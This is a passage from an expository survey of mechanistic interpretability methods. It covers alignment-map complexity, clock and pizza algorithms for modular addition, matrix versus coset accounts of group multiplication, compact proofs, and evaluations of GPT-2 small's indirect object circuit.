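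The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it requires the network to perform the task and they don't. But IIA measures the output after a swap, and a swap between two different sentences usually creates a mixed code. The map can then determine the output, even for sentences the network would get wrong by itself. A network that can't do the task can therefore still have a perfect IIA.

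### Simpler maps after training

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training, in which it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with its accuracy on the task.

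An IIA of 1 is weak evidence by itself, but if a simple map succeeds on a trained model and fails on an untrained copy, training has probably made the variable easier to use. The comparison is imperfect because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Earlier studies had also found above-chance scores on some random networks. In one of the five training runs that Sutter and colleagues checked, the model learned the task but they could not find a good map, even a non-linear one, perhaps because they had trained the map poorly.

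Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss real variables, flexible maps can fit anything, and there is no principle for deciding how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. They checked how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and counted the information needed to describe it, but none of these settled the matter. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the variable is linear, and otherwise examining the trade-off case by case.

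### New inputs and inputs that always agree

If the map works like a lookup table, it should fail on inputs that were not in its training data. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, even the non-linear map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it still scored 100 percent, and a linear map did reasonably well. The trained model seems to represent the order of the names regardless of which names they are, whereas the map for the untrained model had memorised particular names.

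Testing on new inputs can also expose errors that don't come from complicated maps. Suppose a network copies its first input, X1, to the output and ignores its second, X2, and researchers test it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). They propose an algorithm that copies X2 to an intermediate variable and then to the output, and they match that variable to the neuron that carries X1. Every intervention on the variable gives the predicted output, because the two inputs are always equal. On (1, 0), however, the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

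This map involves no computation, so limiting its complexity would not have helped. Adding the condition "only when X1 = X2" to the explanation would make its predictions true, but the explanation would still be wrong about which input causes the output.

### A dormant direction

Linear maps that work on new inputs can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues describe a dispute over subspace patching, which swaps values along a direction. It began in 2024, when Makelov and colleagues argued that the method can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the swap may change the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of changing the intended feature.

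A layer with two numbers, u and v, is enough to show this. The network receives a number x and should output x. It carries x to the output by a route that bypasses the layer. Inside the layer, u equals x, but nothing later reads it. The other number, v, is always 0 in normal use, though the output would respond to it if it changed:

output = x + 2v

With x = 1 as the base and x = −1 as the source, the layer holds (u, v) = (1, 0) on the base and (−1, 0) on the source. Copying only u from the source leaves the output at 1, and so does copying only v, which is 0 in both runs. The diagonal direction is the one in which u and v increase together. Replacing the base's component along it with the source's subtracts 1 from both u and v, because the source lies further down the diagonal. The layer then holds (0, −1), and the output is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, the same as the source's.

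The same swap works for any two values of x, so this direction has a perfect IIA and testing new inputs won't expose the problem. The direction combines a number that varies but doesn't affect the output with a constant that would affect the output if it changed. If the researcher sets both numbers to zero, the output stays at 1, which shows that the network did not need this layer. Removing only the diagonal component would mislead her again, because it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and the output drops to 0.

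Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. In the example, the diagonal direction works every time, so someone who only wants to control the output can rely on it, but it would give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know how the network normally carries x. The two sides can therefore agree on what the swap does and still disagree about whether it reveals a mechanism.

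### What representation adds

Philosophers met a version of this problem long before neural networks were common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program, since someone can always match the object's states to the program's. A common reply was that the match must also respect causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger form of the old argument, because it lets every algorithm fit even with that requirement.

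Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion in a limited sense. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but they don't think every true statement of this kind explains something. One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality that records the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but not whether the second pair matches. A map can compute the missing fact from the other two, so the circuit fits an algorithm that compares each pair separately. Many people would feel that the circuit doesn't really use that algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues think this feeling comes from our standards for good explanations.

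They say that part of a network represents something, such as "these two faces match", only if the part carries information about it, the network uses that information for the task, and the part can get it wrong. Even indirect matches like the one above can meet the first two requirements. The third raises a different problem. Suppose a network treats one unmatched pair as matched. An algorithm that includes this mistake fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no error. To call it an error, a researcher has to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

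Geiger and colleagues justify that preference by pointing to the simpler algorithm's predictions. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she never represented sameness in general. As a similar test on language models, they cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

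Geiger and colleagues do not conclude that maps must always be linear. A variable should help with prediction if the network stores it in a form that its later computation can use for new inputs, and that form may be non-linear. They expect the right limits on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

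## Rival algorithms for modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers have revised their account of which algorithm networks learn for modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse-engineered small transformers that perform the task. Other researchers soon found a second algorithm in very similar networks, and a third group later argued that the two were versions of a single algorithm.

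### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues' main network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds in three steps.

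1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit on the circle. The network stores the angle's sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

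A clock face, with 12 numbers and k = 1, puts consecutive numbers 30 degrees apart. To add 10 and 3, the network would add 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The answer 1 therefore scores cos(0) = 1, but the answers 0 and 2 are only 30 degrees away and score almost as high, at 0.87. A second frequency, k = 5, puts consecutive numbers 150 degrees apart, so the answer 1 still scores 1 but 0 and 2 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both frequencies, the answer 1 has a total of 2, and the answers 0 and 2 each have a total of 0. The next-highest total is now 1, for the answers 3 and 11.

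With 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 at k = 1, so using several frequencies is even more useful. The network used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of their cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent, so the rest seems to have been mostly noise.

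### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm above the "clock". It has to multiply a cosine that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention makes possible, so they also trained a version whose attention was fixed to weight every position equally. This network also placed the numbers on circles, and it reached perfect accuracy, but it used a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza".

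The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the "slice" that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, the operation in each neuron that replaces negative values with zero. The score for an answer c is

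|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second is the clock's score. On the 12-number clock face with k = 1, both 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 give 1. The clock algorithm scores this answer 1 in both cases, but the pizza algorithm scores it 0.97 for 0 + 1 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The pizza algorithm fails completely on 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. The numbers in each pair are opposite each other on the circle, so both midpoints are at the centre, even though the answers are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles that put different pairs opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

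They separated the two algorithms with two measurements:

- Distance irrelevance compares how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b and among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts. The network with fixed attention had a value of 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.
- Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two inputs' embeddings (the vectors that stand for the numbers) affect a logit in the same way. The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings and so treats them alike, while the clock algorithm generally does not. The values were 99.37 percent and 33.36 percent.

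With one circle left in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. Someone who had only the clock formula might have accepted 75 percent as a decent fit with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention the network could use. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks probably use both algorithms, with different circles for each. Many fit neither description. Only about 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of the non-circular networks for later study.

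### One template for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular sum into smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, the remainders of 10 + 9 when divided by 3 and by 4 determine its value modulo 12. The sum, 19, leaves 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves 3 when divided by 4, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. Only 7 is in both of these sets, which mathematicians call cosets.

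The theorem doesn't help with 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that sit close together on a neuron's circle. On the 12-number face, a neuron with k = 1 that responds most strongly to 1 also responds to 0 and 2. At k = 5 the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6 and so on, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 1 also responds to 8 and 6. Only 1 is close to the centre of both groups. A network that combines a few such frequencies can pick out the right answer without exact division.

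To test this, they trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and replaced the neurons' inputs with simple waves fitted to those inputs. The networks stayed accurate in most training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated wave. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

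McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of searching a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. Clock and pizza networks both combine evidence from several frequencies, but they combine their two inputs in different ways. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in each network, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on that difference. A researcher who knew only the shared abstract algorithm could not have predicted which sums would fail.

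The choice of coordinates can also make one algorithm look like two. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a Fourier transform (which breaks a pattern into waves) that suits addition. The pattern becomes much simpler if the numbers are ordered as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵ = 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With the matching transform, *The Discrete-Log Clock* found only a few important frequencies, and the neurons grouped cleanly by frequency. So these networks appear to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

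### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Permutations, or ways of rearranging objects, also form groups. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) trained networks to combine two permutations and proposed that the networks do it by multiplying matrices.

The six permutations of an equilateral triangle's corners form a small group. Each permutation is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle (doing nothing is a rotation by zero) and can be described by a 2 × 2 matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined movement. An assignment of matrices with this property is called a representation. The trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for the permutation that does nothing, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation by 120 or 240 degrees.

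In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. For each candidate c, it computes the trace of the matrix for abc⁻¹. If c is the right answer, this matrix is the identity and the trace is as large as possible. When the matrices are two-dimensional rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

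The main test case was S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits, and removing the remaining variation did not change the loss. Other networks used different representations, and Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general algorithm is universal but the particular circuits are not.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for S₅ and found a different algorithm. Nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, and these values matched cosets.

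The triangle has cosets too. Two of its permutations leave corner 3 in place, one that does nothing and one that swaps corners 1 and 2. Combining these two always gives one of the two, so they form a smaller group inside the larger one, called a subgroup. Following each of them with the same further permutation gives a coset, such as the two permutations that take corner 3 to place 1. The six permutations divide into three cosets according to where corner 3 ends up.

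A neuron can detect whether the product of a and b belongs to one of these cosets. Suppose the network applies b first and then a, and the neuron has to detect whether corner 3 ends up in place 1. The neuron adds two values, one that depends on where b sends corner 3 and one that depends on which place a sends to place 1.

| | b takes corner 3 to place 1 (−2) | b takes it to place 2 (0) | b takes it to place 3 (2) |
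|---|---|---|---|
| a moves place 1 to place 1 (2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a moves place 2 to place 1 (0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| a moves place 3 to place 1 (−2) | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when corner 3 ends up in place 1. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If both neurons output zero, the product is in the coset. For five objects there are 25 such checks, one for each object and place, and together they identify the permutation. Stander and colleagues found that the networks use almost exactly this code, along with similar checks based on other subgroups.

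Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on the network, as Chughtai and colleagues had done with ablations. Stander and colleagues investigated at length why the two studies disagreed, and concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

### Explanations as proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account was right about individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. In the triangle example, every matrix in the representation moves the three arrows from the centre to the corners onto one another. Suppose a neuron's input measures how far one moved arrow points in a fixed direction. That value is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and it is the same for all permutations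 that take that arrow's corner to the same place, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has this form.

In their own account, the network also has neurons for every pair of arrows. This explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest set of arrows has five members for the more common representation and ten for the other, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the former and 100 for the latter.

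Wu and colleagues judged the three accounts by turning them into proofs about the networks' accuracy. The idea comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The obvious proof for a small network is to run every input and count the correct answers. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, called a compact proof. A program constructs one for the group networks as follows.

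1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find a margin by which the idealised network is guaranteed to score the right answer above every other answer.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct only if the margin is larger than the possible difference.

If the margin is 5 and the difference can't exceed 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be as large as 6, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right. The program must never overstate the accuracy, whatever explanation it receives.

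An ablation score is a weaker test than a proof, since the values a researcher substitutes for the unexplained parts may happen to be harmless. Gross and colleagues call a proof a "pessimal ablation" because it has to allow for the most damaging values those parts could take. Anything the explanation leaves out therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results still supported it.

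Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Using their own account of the algorithm, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. The saving should increase for larger groups, since the time for testing every input grows with the cube of the group's size and the time for the proof grows with its square. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network. The matrix account alone, which does not explain how ReLU multiplies the matrices, gave no useful guarantee either.

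For about half of the networks, even the combined account could not guarantee an accuracy above zero. Many of these networks did not fit the account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of arrows. All 100 networks had the regularities that the two earlier studies described, so checking only for those regularities would not have revealed the problem.

A guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation, because the proof may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues admit that this may be true of the assumptions they made in turning the coset account into a proof. A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures enough of the network to account for its accuracy. It doesn't show that the explanation is the only one, and the XOR networks are a reason not to assume that it is.

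### Why proofs are hard to scale

Gross and colleagues developed the method on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. Testing every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.92 percent across 151 networks. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95.3 percent accuracy. A proof that used more of the explanation needed 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2 percent.

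The guarantee falls because real weights contain small irregularities that no explanation covers. Suppose ten parts of a network can each shift a score by 0.5 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 1.6, but a proof has to allow for all ten pointing the same way, for a total of 5. In a deeper network, later layers can also magnify earlier errors. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle to larger proofs. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test every one instead.

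### Testing every step on samples

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed a test that takes less work. They divide the network and the explanation into matching steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, such as an angle, and another translates those terms back into activations. The explanation has to satisfy four axioms on nearly all inputs.

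| | Internal values agree | Network's output survives the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps from the input up to a given point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

A researcher checks each axiom on a sample of inputs. If 20 of 1,000 inputs violate an axiom, its estimated error rate is 2 percent, and a standard formula gives the uncertainty. The second row is needed because errors can accumulate. Three steps that each fail on 2 percent of inputs could together fail on about 6 percent.

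Palumbo and colleagues applied this standard to Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. Most of the original evidence resembled component equivalence, and the ablations resembled component replaceability. None of the original experiments tested several steps of the explanation in sequence. Palumbo and colleagues ran those tests and reported that the interpretation satisfies the axioms.

They did the same for a new network that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or x₁", and up to five variables, each true or false. The network's first block reads the clauses, and its second tries different assignments of true and false, of which there are at most 32.

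These tests also compare the internal values directly, which IIA does not. But they use sampled inputs, so an explanation can pass them and still fail on rare inputs, whereas a compact proof covers every input. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not always sufficient.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

The disputes over clocks, pizzas, matrices and cosets all began with someone's description of an algorithm. Sun and Toneva tried to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without describing it first. They made variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checked whether the network's activations were more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. They counted two sets of activations as similar if a linear map could convert one into the other. Two networks score 0 if the variant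 is always closer, and near 1 if it is closer only about half the time, which means the test can't distinguish them.

They tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

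Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, consistent with earlier studies that had found different circuits in each family. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. To make the variants, they used those earlier studies to identify which parts of each model didn't matter. The method can work without naming an algorithm, but here it still depended on someone having found the circuit.

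Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43, so "the same algorithm" can be a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition that doesn't specify the level leads to absurd results. Under their definition, clock and pizza can be one algorithm at the level of McCracken and colleagues' template and two at the level where the difference between the inputs matters.

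## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

A language model accepts any text, so researchers who want to explain one have to pick a narrow behaviour and test it on samples. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues picked one type of English sentence and tried to explain from start to finish how GPT-2 small completes it. By 2024 their circuit was the most studied in any language model, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Other researchers have tested the same explanation in enough ways that the tests can be compared with each other.

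### The task

The model receives a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. (Flexible alignment maps also scored perfectly on this task with untrained models.) Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, each with two possible name orders. If A is the recipient and B the giver, the example above has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary), while "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" has the order BABA. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

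A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together seem to do much the same.

### From the repeated name to the answer

An attention head "attends" to the earlier words it takes most of its information from. The circuit works as follows on the example prompt.

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous token heads record that the preceding word was "John".
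2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads supply similar information by attending to "went", which holds the record from step 1.
3. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John". They pass the information on in a form that makes the next heads attend less to "John".
4. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".

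| Class of head | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record the preceding word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect the repeated name |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repeated name by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
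| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only on its way to a chosen destination. They looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on. To see what the name movers do in general, they also passed names through these heads' weights. The name they passed in was among the top five predicted words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

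"Cross out the repeated name" doesn't specify whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts and measured the logit difference.

| Name information | Position information correct | Position information reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
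| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position made the model prefer "John", but reversing only the name did not. So the heads mostly steer attention away from a position in the sentence. The everyday description of the algorithm gives the right answer on normal prompts but would not have predicted these results.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

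To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues ablated every other attention head by replacing its output with its average over prompts from the same template with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave an apple to". The average keeps what all such prompts share, for instance that a name is likely to come next, and removes information about which name was repeated. They left the MLP blocks in place, so the circuit explains only the attention heads' part in the task. The model can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first one.

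"Interpretability in the Wild" measures faithfulness by comparing the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's, which was 3.56. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. The omission shows up only if she removes that circuit from both her explanation and the model, because the explanation then has nothing left while the model still works. Completeness generalises this check. For a set of heads K within the circuit, the incompleteness score is

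|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model. The score should be small for every K.

K can be any of about 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the scores were small. When they searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, the score reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

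Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. A head passes if removing some set of other heads makes it important. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was only 1 percent of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their larger circuit did. Removing heads at random easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so a researcher who relied on faithfulness would have chosen the worse explanation.

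### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify three heads that write most of the answer, then removed all three to check that they had not missed any. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, called backup name movers, now copied the name, although they had contributed little before.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes ablation understate what a part normally does. Suppose the name movers add 3 points to the logit difference, and other heads add 2.8 points more than usual once the name movers are gone. Ablation will show a loss of 0.2, and a researcher may conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching avoids the problem by holding the other heads at their normal values while it measures the direct contribution. Both numbers are correct, since the name movers contributed 3 points to this answer but deleting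 them would lower the logit difference by only 0.2. A researcher who wants to remove the behaviour from the model would therefore have to do more than delete these heads.

Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads with an arbitrary cut-off, and only four closely resemble name movers in normal operation. Part of the repair also came from the negative name movers, which subtracted less after the removal, and one of them began to help. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

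### The score under other ablations

The 87 percent figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the indirect object circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
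| Replace outputs with those from one three-name prompt, not an average | Lower |
| Ignore which word positions each head should work at | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning it preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit in that form, the median score was well over 100 percent.

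The order of averaging affects the score. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 on both, the averages are 2.5 and 2, which gives a score of 80 percent. The separate percentages are 50 and 200, which average 125. The percentage can be enormous on a prompt where the full model hardly prefers either name, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

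Miller and colleagues think no single ablation method is always right, because the choice of method can change the task the circuit has to perform. They showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had built by hand to calculate what share of the preceding characters are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit when researchers replace its value with zero, which destroys the position information, but not when they replace it with the value from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network and a similar one, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct answer and to search for it.

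Miller and colleagues recommend replacing outputs with zero if the circuit is supposed to include whatever makes GPT-2 small expect a name at all, and with averages if it only has to choose the right name once a name is expected. The 87 percent figure measures how well the circuit does the second, narrower task.

### Ordinary prompts where the circuit fails

An average is also a poor guide to the worst cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, which supplied the values for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they compared the circuit's predictions with the model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They looked at the worst pairs in this sample and did not design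 prompts to fool the circuit.

The mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. The maximum occurred on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them". The replacement prompt mentioned Samuel and Adam, and ended by saying that a third man, Daniel, "gave a drink to". "Them" is a natural next word there, so the heads outside the circuit were probably supplying the ending of the replacement prompt.

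Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the circuit did especially badly with these objects across the whole sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when a romantic object appears. They had no direct evidence for this, and the prompts used only eight objects.

Wang and colleagues' test was less strict because it took the replacement values from the same template. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that mixing the prompts is justified because nothing in the published explanation depends on the object or the place. Their test fairly challenges the claim that the other heads don't matter. But KL divergence covers every word the model might predict, whereas Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain the choice between two names.

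When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept the place and object the same in both prompts, the mean divergence fell to 0.59 and 99 percent of pairs were below 2.49, but the maximum was still 8.83. The remaining failures are harder to excuse. One prompt described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicted "Stephen", but the circuit predicted "Jacob". In all ten of the worst cases they list, the circuit repeated the giver's name, which is the mistake the S-inhibition heads are supposed to prevent.

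Other circuits can do better on this test. GPT-2 small also has a circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. With matched prompts, the circuit's worst divergence in a million pairs was 0.60.

### Statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes what an ideal circuit would look like and bases three statistical tests on that description.

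- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as to fall short of it.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should reveal nothing about the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit for comparison.

Two circuits that researchers had built into transformers by hand passed all three tests, but the indirect object circuit failed them all. But equivalence is a very strict requirement. If the logit difference were 3.1 for a circuit and 3.56 for the model on every prompt, the circuit would always choose the right name and still fail the equivalence test, because it would never outscore the model.

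The minimality result and Wang and colleagues' report that every head matters can both be true, because they come from different tests. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could remove other heads first to bring out each one's importance. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit. A backup head can easily pass the first test while its connections fail the second. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness.

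Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compared the indirect object circuit with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 percent of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size. Oddly, when they replaced activations with values from a similar prompt, replacing those of the whole model did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

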